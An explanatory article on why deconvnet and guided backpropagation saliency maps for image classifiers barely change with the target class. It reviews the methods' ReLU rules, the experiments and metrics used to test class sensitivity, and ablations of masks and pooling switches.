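# Why deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps barely change with the target class

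## Three ways to send a class score back through a ReLU

Deconvnets, guided backpropagation and plain gradient maps are methods for visualizing what an image classifier responded to in a photograph. Each takes a class score from the classifier's output and sends it backward through the network, layer by layer, to produce a value for every pixel, forming an image. All three date from 2013 and 2014. They differ only in how they pass values back through the ReLU, a simple operation that occurs throughout the network. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found that deconvnets and guided backpropagation give much cleaner pictures than the plain gradient, but that those pictures stay almost the same whichever class the user selects.

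People use these maps because a deep network gives an answer without reasons. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) lists uses for explanation methods, including debugging models that have learned a spurious correlation and investigating why a model failed. It also warns that an explanation produced after training may not reflect how the model actually made its prediction.

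### From pixels to class scores

The classifiers are convolutional networks, which are built from filters, small grids of weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products, then shifts the filter along and repeats. The resulting grid of sums, called a feature map, has high values where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. Each layer has many filters, and the next layer takes their feature maps as input, so later filters respond to combinations of earlier patterns.

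A ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows each convolution. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so 5 stays 5 and −7 becomes 0. Many networks also use max-pooling, which shrinks each feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Fully connected layers come near the top, and each of their units takes a weighted sum of all the units in the layer below. The last of these layers produces one number per class, called the class score or logit, and a final softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

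In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a typical convolutional network on 1.3 million labelled ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The network takes a colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels, applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, and keeps the maximum in each 3-by-3 window. Four more convolutional layers and two fully connected layers follow before the softmax.

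Maps usually start from the class score rather than the class probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave the reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, for the related task of generating artificial images to fit a class. The probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. When they used the probability instead of the score, the images were less clear.

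### The backward pass

To make a map, the user picks a target class, which need not be the one the network predicted. The program sets the signal to 1 at that class's score and 0 at every other score, then works back through the layers to the pixels. In the plain gradient method, the signal at each unit is the derivative of the class score with respect to that unit's value. It is positive if a slight increase in the value would raise the score and negative if it would lower the score.

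Convolutional and fully connected layers are easy to reverse because the signal travels back along the same connections and is multiplied by the same weights. If a unit feeds two units above it through weights of 2 and −1, and those two carry signals of 3 and 4, the unit receives 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. This step needs the network's weights but no record of the activations the image produced on the forward pass.

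Max-pooling does need such a record. If a window holds the values 0, 3, 1 and 2, only the 3 goes forward. A small change to any of the other values would not change the output, so the backward pass sends the whole signal to the position of the 3 and nothing to the rest. The program must therefore store the position of the maximum in each window, and these stored positions are the pooling switches.

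Sending a score back through a ReLU also requires a record from the forward pass. A ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so its derivative is 1 where the input was positive and 0 where it was negative. The forward mask records which ReLUs were active on a given image. The plain gradient applies this mask at every ReLU. Deconvnet and guided backpropagation depart from the derivative at this step.

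### The three rules

In what follows, y is a ReLU's input during the forward pass, R is the signal it receives from the layer above during the backward pass, and T is the signal it sends to the layer below. The expression 1(y > 0) equals 1 when y is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Method | Rule at each ReLU | Records of the image that it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | T = R · 1(y > 0) | forward masks, pooling switches |
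| Deconvnet | T = R · 1(R > 0) | pooling switches |
| Guided backpropagation | T = R · 1(y > 0) · 1(R > 0) | forward masks, pooling switches |

The factor 1(R > 0) sets negative backward signals to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This is a ReLU applied to the backward signal, so it is called the backward ReLU. The deconvnet applies the backward ReLU without the forward mask, while guided backpropagation applies both.

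*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), which introduced guided backpropagation, includes a small example with nine ReLUs in a 3-by-3 grid. Each line of the table below gives one row of the grid.

| Forward input y | Signal from above R | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 5 | −2, 3, −1 | −2, 0, −1 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
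| 2, −5, −7 | 6, −3, 1 | 6, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 1 | 6, 0, 0 |
| −3, 2, 4 | 2, −1, 3 | 0, −1, 3 | 2, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 3 |

Five of the nine forward inputs are positive, so the plain gradient passes five signals, three of them negative. The deconvnet also passes five signals, all positive, but three of them go through ReLUs that were inactive in the forward pass. For example, the ReLU in the middle of the top row had a forward input of −1, so a small change to that input would not have affected anything above it, yet the deconvnet passes a signal of 3 through it. Guided backpropagation passes only the 6 and the lower 3, the two positive signals that reach active ReLUs.

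*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) expresses the guided rule as a single test. If a is the ReLU's output and R is the signal being sent back, R passes wherever a · R is positive. Because a is never negative, the product is positive only when the ReLU was active and R is positive. Adding a tiny positive constant to every a gives the deconvnet's test, because the first factor is then always positive and only the sign of R matters.

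Over many layers the guided rule becomes very selective. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel stands out in the map only if some path joins it to the chosen output on which every ReLU was active and every derivative from one unit to the next is positive. Such a path does not guarantee a bright pixel, because each unit adds up what it receives from all its connections before the backward ReLU acts. A contribution of 3 along a good path disappears if another connection brings −4. The plain gradient does not require positive derivatives. Two negative derivatives in a row multiply to a positive one, so the gradient still reaches pixels that raise the class score by suppressing a unit that lowers it.

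Only the plain gradient is a derivative of anything the network computes. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the deconvnet and their own method yield an "imputed" version of the gradient. *Salient deconvolutional networks*, by Mahendran and Vedaldi, compares a wider family of eight backward constructions and makes the same point about them. It calls the plain gradient version SaliNet, and it gives the name DeSaliNet to a hybrid that applies both the forward mask and the backward ReLU, much as guided backpropagation does. Of the three notable members of the family (the deconvnet, SaliNet and DeSaliNet), only SaliNet has an immediate interpretation.

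### What the methods were for

Zeiler and Fergus designed the deconvnet, the first of the three methods, to find what excites the feature maps in the middle of a network, not to explain class scores. They adapted a technique that Zeiler and others had proposed for learning features without labels, and used it only to probe a trained network. To examine one activation, they set every other activation in its layer to zero and passed the result down by repeating three steps. They first unpooled, using the switches to put each value back where the maximum had been. They then rectified the result, which is the backward ReLU step, and filtered it with flipped copies of the network's filters.

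They justified the middle step as a way to get a valid reconstruction. A ReLU makes the feature maps in the forward network non-negative, so a valid reconstruction of a feature map should be non-negative too. By that reasoning, it is natural to apply a ReLU in the backward direction, even though calculating a derivative does not include that step.

Zeiler and Fergus made two claims about the resulting pictures. The first is that each picture resembles a small piece of the input image, with its structures weighted by how much they contributed to the activation, because the switches are specific to that image. The second is that the pictures "implicitly show which parts of the input image are discriminative", because the network had learned to tell classes apart. The first claim follows closely from how the pictures are constructed. The second follows less directly, since a unit in the middle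 of a network can respond strongly to something that matters little to the final score.

Zeiler and Fergus's own experiments show that the strongest feature map and the class score can depend on different parts of an image. They slid a grey square over test images and recorded both the activity of the strongest feature map in the fifth layer and the probability of the correct class. The two agreed in a photograph of a dog, where the strongest feature was the dog's face and covering it sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature was the text on its side, but the classifier depended most on the wheel. In a third image, the feature picked out human faces, while the classifier depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explained the mismatch by noting that the classifier uses several feature maps at once. They also found that a map's activity dropped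 when the square covered the region shown in its deconvnet picture, and took this as confirmation that the picture showed what stimulated the map. That is a fair reading, but it supports the pictures as accounts of single feature maps and leaves open what they would show for a class.

Simonyan and colleagues published only a month later and started from the class. Their motivating case was a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixels, so that the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image I₀ a linear function approximates its score S:

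S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the derivative of S with respect to the image, taken at I₀.

The vector w has one entry per pixel and colour channel. The displayed map shows, for each pixel, the largest absolute value across the colour channels. The plain gradient carries negative signals all the way to the pixels, and only the display step drops their sign. The map marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the class score most, and the hope was that these pixels lie on the object.

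Simonyan and colleagues tested that hope in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where entrants had to draw boxes around objects. For each of the network's five most probable classes, they used the strongest pixels of the map to model the object's colours and the weakest to model the background's, then had a standard segmentation program fill in the outline. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained without boxes or outlines. But locating an object doesn't show that a map explains the class, because in a photograph with one prominent object, a map that always highlighted that object would do well whichever class it started from.

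The same paper contains the first comparison of the two methods. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet's filtering and unpooling steps are exactly the gradients of convolution and max-pooling. Of the three operations, only the ReLU is handled differently, because the gradient method uses the sign of the ReLU's input and the deconvnet uses the sign of the backward signal. They called this "slightly different" and concluded that gradient methods generalise the deconvnet, because gradients can be computed for any unit, including a class score. The methods also differ in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale activity across neighbouring feature maps. The deconvnet skips these layers on the way back, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this has little influence on the pictures.

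Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation after trying to see what units had learned in a network that used stride-two convolutions instead of max-pooling. Without max-pooling, a deconvnet has no switches, and it also ignores the forward mask. Nothing from the forward pass therefore shapes the signal on its way down, and the picture for a given unit is the same for every photograph. This was acceptable for the first three layers, where one pattern is enough to describe what a filter responds to, but the pictures for higher layers lost recognisable structure. Springenberg and colleagues suggested that this happens because a high unit responds to many different-looking inputs, so no single image sums them up and a sensible reconstruction has to depend on a particular photograph.

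"Striving for Simplicity" introduced guided backpropagation, which restores the forward mask and keeps the backward ReLU. The mask supplies the information about the input image that previously came from the switches. The paper justified the backward ReLU in a new way, as a filter against negative signals from neurons that reduce the activity of the unit being visualized. It claimed sharper pictures of "descriptive image regions" than earlier methods gave, with or without switches, but did not test whether those regions belonged to one class more than another.

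People soon took sharp maps to be good explanations. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) placed all three methods in one category, which they described as aiming to find how much each pixel contributes to a chosen activation. They compared maps for two photographs, one of a small blue bird and one of a saxophone, and judged that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest view of the features important for classification. They computed every map for the photograph's own class, so the comparison could not show whether a method highlights the evidence for "saxophone" or just whatever is prominent in the photograph.

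### Where the target class enters

Mahendran and Vedaldi write the map as a function of two sources of information for the backward pass. One is a selector, which marks the output unit to picture. The other is side information from the forward pass, which consists of the forward masks and pooling switches. The target class enters only through the selector, because the image fixes the masks and switches before anyone chooses a class. Changing the target from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball" moves a single 1 to another position in the starting signal and leaves every mask and switch unchanged.

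The two sources differ greatly in size. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the first pooling layer produces 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 values, so that layer alone stores 290,400 positions, while the target is one choice among 1,000 classes. This imbalance also makes the early deconvnet pictures harder to interpret. Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine images that activated each feature map most strongly, and Mahendran and Vedaldi observe that these photographs already represented the unit before the deconvnet was applied. A deconvnet picture could therefore look specific to its unit because of the photograph chosen for it.

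The plain gradient uses the same switches and masks, so the imbalance cannot fully explain why the modified maps barely change. The backward ReLU alone does not remove the influence of the class either, because it tests the sign of R, which is computed from the chosen score. In the 3-by-3 example, suppose that a second class sent back the same signal with every sign reversed. The deconvnet would then pass 2 and 1 in the corners of the top row, 3 in the centre and 1 in the middle of the bottom row, none of which are positions it passed for the first class. The plain gradient would return its earlier values with the signs flipped, so the two pictures would be identical once absolute values were taken for display. At a single ReLU, then, the modified rules can respond to a change of class more visibly than the gradient does. If their finished maps look alike, the cause must be how the signals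 for different classes combine over many units and layers.

A method is class-insensitive if its map stays nearly the same when the target class changes but the image and the network don't. The comparison is of the pattern across the pixels. Programs commonly rescale a map before displaying it, so a fainter version of the same picture counts as the same map. Some similarity is expected even from a method that accurately shows what each score depends on. The scores for two breeds of terrier may well depend on the same ears and muzzle, so the informative comparisons are between classes with little in common.

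The property matters because "why this class?" is nearly always a question about alternatives. The photograph of the pomeranian also contained a ball, and when Zeiler and Fergus covered the dog's face but not the ball, the network's top prediction changed to "tennis ball". Someone who asks why the network first predicted "pomeranian" wants to know what favoured the dog over the ball. A method that draws the same outlines for both classes can't show them that. Similarly, a developer might suspect that a classifier identifies some breed by the lawn behind it. If the map for an unrelated class shows the same dog, a sharp picture of the dog is no evidence that the dog produced the score, however reassuring it looks.

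## Experiments that change the target and compare the maps

The direct test for class insensitivity is to change only the target class and compare the two maps. Several groups ran versions of this test between 2016 and 2021, and all found that guided backpropagation maps hardly change. They disagree about the plain gradient, partly because the usual measures of difference between maps do not show whether the maps cover different parts of the image.

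### Swapping the neuron

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the test in 2016 on AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier similar to Zeiler and Fergus's network. They passed a photograph of a house through the network, stored the masks and switches, and ran the backward pass from three starting signals. One selected the most active neuron, another selected a random neuron whose picture was not blank, and the third was a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer, which does not represent any class. They did this with the deconvnet, DeSaliNet and the plain gradient, starting both from the last pooling layer and from the class scores.

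With each method, the three starting signals gave almost the same picture, particularly in the deeper layers. Even the mixture, which combines all 1,000 classes when it starts from the class scores, gave a picture like the one for the top class. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the pictures depend mainly on the masks and switches and describe the selected neuron poorly.

The pictures from the class scores did cover more of the photograph than those from the pooling layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi attributed this to the architecture. A neuron in the pooling layer connects to only part of the image, and its picture fades towards the edges of that part even when the filters have random weights.

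Simonyan and colleagues had found that gradient maps for class scores tend to land on the main object, which seems to conflict with the swap experiment. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that the plain gradient and DeSaliNet highlight whatever foreground object the network detected on the forward pass. The masks and switches determine which object that is, so choosing another class does not move the highlight to another object. The deconvnet lacks the forward masks and gives a nearly uniform response across the image when it starts from the class scores, so its map stays the same partly because it does not pick out any object.

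Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the maps by eye and gave no numerical score. They also rescaled each printed map to its own range of values and compressed the extremes, so the maps for two classes could differ in how strongly they highlight the house without the difference showing in print. The experiment supports a claim about the map's pattern, but it doesn't show how large the remaining differences are.

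### Random classes on many images

Nie and colleagues measured how much the maps change with the target class. They used VGG-16, a deeper ImageNet classifier with 16 layers of weights, and began with a photograph of a tabby cat. They made maps for the highest-scoring class and for several classes picked at random. The gradient maps changed greatly from class to class, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps looked almost the same for every class.

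They then took 10,000 images from the ImageNet test set. For each image, they picked two classes at random, made a map for each and calculated the L2 distance between the maps, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. They averaged the distances over all the images, once for the trained VGG-16 and once for a copy with random weights. In both networks, the average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for the deconvnet than for guided backpropagation, which Nie and colleagues interpreted as a trade-off between class sensitivity and a cleaner picture.

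The random choice of classes limits what this test can show. When a program picks two of 1,000 classes, the chance that one of them is the photograph's labelled class is 2 in 1,000, or about 20 images out of 10,000. Almost every comparison is therefore between maps for two classes that are not the photograph's label. Such a comparison can show whether a method's map depends on the target, but not whether the method can find the evidence for an object that is really there.

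In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) made a more demanding comparison, between the map for an image's true class and the map for a random class. They used 200 images from the ImageNet validation set and tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network in which shortcut connections carry signals around groups of layers. They measured the similarity of the maps with SSIM (structural similarity), which equals 1 when two images are identical.

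SSIM was very close to 1 for methods whose backward signal converges, meaning that it ends up pointing in nearly the same direction whatever signal it started from. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8 on VGG-16, and the same two clusters appeared on ResNet-50. Sixt and colleagues describe the scores by group. They class every modified backward rule they tested as converging except DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity on an image with its activity on a reference such as a blurred copy. By that classification, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet belong with the methods whose maps hardly change.

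### From panda to busby

Nie and colleagues also changed the target indirectly, by changing the network's prediction. They applied the fast gradient sign method, an attack that shifts every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that increases the network's error, to a photograph of a panda. The altered image still looks like the same panda to a person, but VGG-16 classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. They then made maps of both images, each for the class the network predicted. The gradient map changed greatly, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same.

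For the modified rules, this result is stronger than one from changing only the target. The prediction could change only if some activity inside the network changed too, and Nie and colleagues note that the states of the ReLUs in the intermediate layers were different. The two maps therefore had different targets and somewhat different masks, but still looked alike. The image had barely changed, so one would expect similar maps if they are filtered copies of it.

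The gradient result is harder to interpret because the attack changed the image, the masks and the target together, and a gradient can change considerably when the masks do, even for a fixed target. Nie and colleagues took the result as confirmation that the gradient highlights the pixels that matter for the classification. But their test did not include a map of the altered image for "panda", which would have separated the effect of the target from that of the image and masks.

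### Whether plain gradients depend on the class

Later papers disagree on what the 2016 experiment found. Nie and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi among those who had observed that the plain gradient is very sensitive to the class. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) cites the same experiment as showing that gradient, deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps all tend to be class-insensitive. The second reading is more accurate, because Mahendran and Vedaldi included the plain gradient in the swap test and reported that its pictures, like the others, barely differed.

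The two groups' observations about the gradient may both be correct. They used different networks and images, but the more important difference is probably how they compared the maps. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged by eye whether fuzzy maps showed the same thing. Nie and colleagues compared maps pixel by pixel, and two noisy maps can differ greatly by that measure even when they cover the same object.

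The L2 distance between two maps can be the same whether the highlight moves to another place or one pixel changes sign. Suppose an image is a row of four pixels and an object occupies the two on the left. The maps (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) both cover the object and leave the background blank, and the distance between them is 2. The map (0, 0, 1, 1) covers only the background, and its distance from (1, 1, 0, 0) is also 2.

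Taking absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did for display, would make the first two maps identical. It would not remove noise in the size of the values. For two maps scaled to length 1, the distance d depends only on their cosine similarity c, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have no pixel in common:

d² = 2 − 2c

Maps with no pixel in common are therefore 1.41 apart. If two maps cover the same object but have independent, normally distributed values at each pixel, their absolute values have an average cosine similarity of about 0.64, which puts them about 0.85 apart. Noise over a single object can thus produce more than half the distance between two maps that don't overlap.

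A large L2 distance between maps for different classes shows that the map depends on which score the backward pass started from, but not that it has found the pixels that support one class over another. The random network had not learned any class, so it contained no evidence for a map to locate. Its gradient maps still differed by a much larger average distance than the maps from the modified rules.

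Blank maps cause a different problem, because they make a method look more class-sensitive without showing where the evidence for a class lies. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) reports average L2 distances between maps for two randomly selected classes, 981 and 589, using 1,000 ImageNet images and VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. One method it tested was deep Taylor decomposition, a backward rule that passes on only positive relevance scores. On some images, the method's two maps were practically the same and the distance was zero. On others, the class with a negative score got a map of zeros while the class with a positive score got a visible map, and the resulting large distance raised the average.

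SSIM does not settle the matter either. It compares two maps a and b within a small window, calculates a score from their means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_ab, and averages the scores over all windows:

SSIM = (2μ_a μ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) / [(μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂)]

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Where both maps are blank, every other term in the formula is zero and the score is exactly 1, so shared empty background counts as perfect agreement. Suppose two noisy maps cover the same 40% of an image with unrelated values. Their covariance there is close to zero, so those windows score close to 0 and the average over the image is about 0.6. The average is also about 0.6 if the two maps cover separate objects that each take up 20% of the image, because windows where only one map is blank also score close to 0.

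The range of 0.4 to 0.8 that Sixt and colleagues found for the second group could therefore come from either maps that change with the class or maps that show the same object with different noise. A score very close to 1 is easier to interpret, because the maps must agree nearly everywhere. However, two maps that are blank over the same 95% of the image will score at least about 0.95 even if they differ everywhere else. This matters more for guided backpropagation, which removes much of the background, than for the deconvnet.

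When the target changes, the individual pixel values in a plain gradient map change much more than those in maps from the modified rules. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures suggest that the region the gradient map covers changes far less than its pixel values do. Neither experiment measured the region separately from the noise, so how closely a gradient map follows the class remains uncertain.

### Photographs with two objects

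A better test uses a photograph that contains two classes of object, because a map that follows the target should move from one object to the other when the target changes. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the usual datasets helped to hide class insensitivity. Most of the images used in this kind of work come from MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, which have a single object class per image, so a map that always outlines the object does not look wrong.

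*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* includes an example with a dog and a cat. The guided backpropagation maps for "bull mastiff" and "tiger cat" should highlight different animals, but they are nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues show a similar case for one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, a related method that sends back only positive contributions. They made maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" with VGG-16 and scaled both to between 0 and 1. The L1 norm of the difference between the maps, which is the sum of their absolute differences, was 0.000371. These are single examples, but they rule out the explanation that the maps match because there is no separate object for each to highlight, which remains possible when neither target is in the photograph.

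Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, measured the correlation between the maps for the classes in which the network was most and least confident. Guided backpropagation did worst, and its maps for "cat" and "bed" were almost identical. The plain gradient did better. Unlike L2 distance, correlation ignores differences in overall brightness, but it still compares maps pixel by pixel. This result does not settle the dispute about gradients, because noise lowers the correlation between two gradient maps even if both highlight the cat.

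Rebuffi and colleagues also compared VGG-16's maps for the most and least predicted classes, using rank correlation, which considers only the order of the pixels by brightness. Some methods that add up signed gradients gave negatively correlated maps. A low score normally counts as a sign of class sensitivity, but a strongly negative one can also mean that one map is the negative of the other, with the same outlines in the same places. The least predicted class is also unlikely to be present in the photograph, so a method can do well on this test without finding a second object.

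### Overlap between the brightest pixels

Measuring the overlap between the brightest parts of two maps comes closer to testing whether they highlight the same place. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) made a map for each of the network's top two predictions for every image. They kept the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and calculated the share that the two maps had in common. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 5% is about 2,500 pixels, and two sets of that size placed at random would share about 5% of their pixels.

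Williamson and colleagues sampled 1,000 validation images for each combination of network and dataset and kept those that the network classified correctly. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50% (one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p < 0.05). This standard is lenient, because an overlap just below 50% is still almost ten times what chance would produce. However, some overlap can be justified, because a network's first and second choices are often similar.

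They tested CASE, their own method for separating competing classes, and five methods related to Grad-CAM, but not guided backpropagation, the deconvnet or the plain gradient at the pixels. Grad-CAM weights each feature map of a late convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds up the weighted maps. This produces a coarse heat map, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. The following table shows which of the five methods passed on ImageNet.

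| Network and layer | Methods that passed |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM, ScoreCAM |
| DenseNet, last convolutional layer | all five (AblationCAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM, ScoreCAM) |
| DenseNet, final normalization layer | ScoreCAM |
| ResNet | ScoreCAM |
| VGG | Grad-CAM++ |

CASE passed in every row. In the main comparison, which used the last convolutional layer of DenseNet, the five existing methods passed in 10 of 20 combinations of method and network. Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet.

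Grad-CAM applies a ReLU once, to the finished sum, and not at every layer of the backward pass. These failures therefore matter for interpreting guided backpropagation, because they show that maps for two classes can overlap heavily without the backward ReLU that distinguishes deconvnet and guided backpropagation from the gradient. Grad-CAM does share with those two methods the imbalance that Mahendran and Vedaldi described. Its feature maps come from the forward pass and are the same for every target, so the class can change only their weights. If a few feature maps are strong in one place, many different weightings will put the peak there.

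The coarseness of the heat map may also raise the overlap. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 use a 7 by 7 grid, and 5% of its 49 positions is about two and a half. After enlargement, the brightest 5% of pixels lie mostly around the highest peak, so two classes that share this peak will have a high overlap even if the rest of their maps differ. Guided backpropagation produces fine lines at image resolution, so the same cut-off would select scattered edges, and the scores would not be directly comparable with those in the table.

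The results for DenseNet depended heavily on the choice of layer. In its last convolutional layer, fewer than 20 channels, or feature maps, were active on average for each class, and which ones depended on the class. Williamson and colleagues retrained this network on CIFAR-100 from five random starting points, and every method passed each time. In the final normalization layer, which is closer to the class scores, nearly all the channels were active, and four of the five existing methods failed.

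## Experiments that remove one ingredient at a time

Besides the network's weights and the target class, a guided backpropagation map depends on three ingredients: the backward ReLU, the forward masks and the pooling switches. Several groups have removed or replaced these ingredients one at a time to see how the map changed. Their results explain fairly well why the maps resemble the photograph, but explain less about why they barely change with the class.

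### A network run in reverse

Mahendran and Vedaldi built a general scheme that covers all three methods. Each layer of the classifier has a partner that works in the opposite direction. The partner takes the signal from the layer above and, if it needs one, a record that the forward layer saved while processing the image:

forward layer: x → (y, r)

reverse layer: (ŷ, r) → x̂

Here x and y are the forward layer's input and output, r is the saved record, and x̂ and ŷ are backward signals with the same shapes as x and y. Together, the reverse layers form a function of the selector (the chosen neuron) and the side information (the saved records).

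The result depends heavily on how much r contains. If a layer saved its whole input, its partner could return that input exactly, whatever the signal from above. The picture would then be a perfect copy of the photograph, whichever neuron the user selected. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore worked out the least information each kind of layer must save to calculate a derivative. For ReLUs this is the forward mask, and for max-pooling it is the switches, neither of which records how strong an activation was.

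### Eight variants

The scheme leaves open how to undo max-pooling and how to undo a ReLU. For max-pooling, the program can use the switches to put each value back where the maximum was, or it can put the value at the centre of the window, which requires no record. For a ReLU, it can apply the forward mask, the backward ReLU, both or neither. Together, these options give eight variants. The table shows what information each variant takes from the photograph.

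| Step at each ReLU | Unpooling with switches | Unpooling to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Mask and backward ReLU | masks and switches (DeSaliNet) | masks |
| Backward ReLU only | switches (deconvnet) | nothing |
| Mask only | masks and switches (plain gradient) | masks |
| Neither | switches | nothing |

Mahendran and Vedaldi printed all eight results for a photograph of a trilobite, starting from the most active neuron in the last pooling layer, and compared them by eye. The backward ReLU made the largest difference. No variant without it recovered the edges in the photograph, and adding it to the plain gradient turned a fuzzy patch into a picture with visible structure.

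The masks came next and made the pictures significantly sharper. The switches improved clarity only slightly, which Mahendran and Vedaldi had not expected. With centre unpooling, the variant that used both the masks and the backward ReLU still showed recognisable structure, and they judged it arguably crisper than the deconvnet with its switches.

The backward ReLU is a fixed rule and contains no information about the photograph. A deconvnet with centre unpooling has no record of the photograph either, so the structure in its picture comes from the network's weights. Recovering the photograph's edges requires the backward ReLU together with masks or switches, which supply the image content.

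Springenberg and colleagues had already run a smaller experiment of this kind. Their network had no max-pooling, so once it was trained they replaced its strided steps with 2-by-2 max-pooling to obtain switches. The deconvnet failed completely without the switches, while guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without them. They concluded that the pattern of active ReLUs takes the place of the switches. They suspected that adding the pooling after training had put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they also tested a network trained with max-pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet.

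The switches thus add little to a method that already uses the masks, but they are the only information about the image that a deconvnet uses.

### How much of the photograph the records contain

A map made by a fixed backward rule may use only part of the information in the masks and switches. To measure how much information they contain, Mahendran and Vedaldi adapted a method from *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015), which trains a second network to reconstruct the original image from a classifier's features alone. They also gave the second network the masks, the switches or both, and measured the L2 error of its reconstructions on validation images.

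Adding the switches to the masks reduced the error by 46%, while adding the masks to the switches reduced it by only 15%. With switches alone, the error was 36% lower than with masks alone.

This reverses the ranking from the eight variants, where the masks helped more than the switches. But the two experiments measured different things. A trained network can learn any use for a switch, whereas the backward rules use it only to decide where to put a value. L2 error also depends on the colour and brightness of large smooth areas, while Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the eight variants mainly by their edges.

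The percentages do not show how much of the reconstruction came from the side information, because they leave out the error of a network that received only the output. Such a network can recover a good deal. "Inverting Visual Representations" found that reconstructions from all 1,000 of AlexNet's class scores were blurry but kept the photograph's colours and the rough positions of its objects. Most of that information was in the small values for classes outside the top five.

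The same paper provides separate evidence that an on-off pattern can contain most of an image. In AlexNet's first two fully connected layers, every nonzero activation was replaced with the same positive number, chosen to keep the overall length of the vector unchanged. This left only the information about which units were active, which is what a forward mask records. The images reconstructed from these activations hardly changed, whereas setting a random half of the activations to zero degraded them more.

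Among the paper's networks with ReLUs, the on-off code appeared only in the one trained to classify images with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. Reconstructions from its autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, were very sensitive to the same replacement. Activation strength still mattered in the classification network, where removing the weakest half of the activations did much less harm than removing a random half. This suggests that strength indicates how important a unit is.

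### The comparison with Fourier phase

Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the side information to phase in a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of striped waves. Each wave's amplitude sets the contrast of its stripes, and its phase sets their position. Adding Δθ to the phase of a wave with frequency ω shifts it by −Δθ/ω. If the stripes repeat every 8 pixels, a quarter-cycle change moves them by 2 pixels, and a half-cycle change moves them by 4 pixels, which swaps light and dark.

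If a program randomizes the amplitudes in an image's Fourier transform but keeps the phases, the rebuilt image still shows the edges of the original. Mahendran and Vedaldi printed such an image beside DeSaliNet and deconvnet pictures that they had started from random positive signals, and the results looked similar. The strengths of the waves or starting signals were random, but the information about position and sign came from the photograph, so the edges remained visible in all three.

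The switches record the positions of the strongest filter responses. The backward ReLU helps to restore their sign by keeping the returning signal non-negative, like the ReLU's forward output. DeSaliNet also sets the returning signal to zero wherever the forward output was zero.

The plain gradient uses the same positions, but the signs may not match. An active unit can receive a negative signal, which adds its filter's pattern to the map with light and dark reversed. In the Fourier comparison, this corresponds to a half-cycle phase error. When many patterns overlap and some are reversed, they can cancel along edges that would otherwise appear. This is consistent with the fuzzy gradient maps, but it is an argument by analogy, not a measurement.

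The comparison also suggests why changing the class might barely affect the modified maps. If a new class changes only the strengths of the signals, it acts like a change in amplitude and leaves the edges in place. In the plain gradient, a new class can also reverse the signs of signals at active units.

### Why the deconvnet needs max-pooling

The deconvnet ignores the forward masks, so its picture of the photograph has to come from the pooling layers. *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) gave an early sign of this when it compared deconvnet pictures from networks with different kinds of pooling. The picture showed many of the photograph's edges with max-pooling, but had no discernible structure with average pooling, which has no winning position to record.

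The paper's own method, stochastic pooling, picks a position in each window at random, using probabilities calculated from the activations. Repeated samples gave pictures similar to those from max-pooling, with small local distortions. The paper also tested making every position in a window equally likely, and concluded from the results that the original probabilities encode significant structural information, especially in the lower layers.

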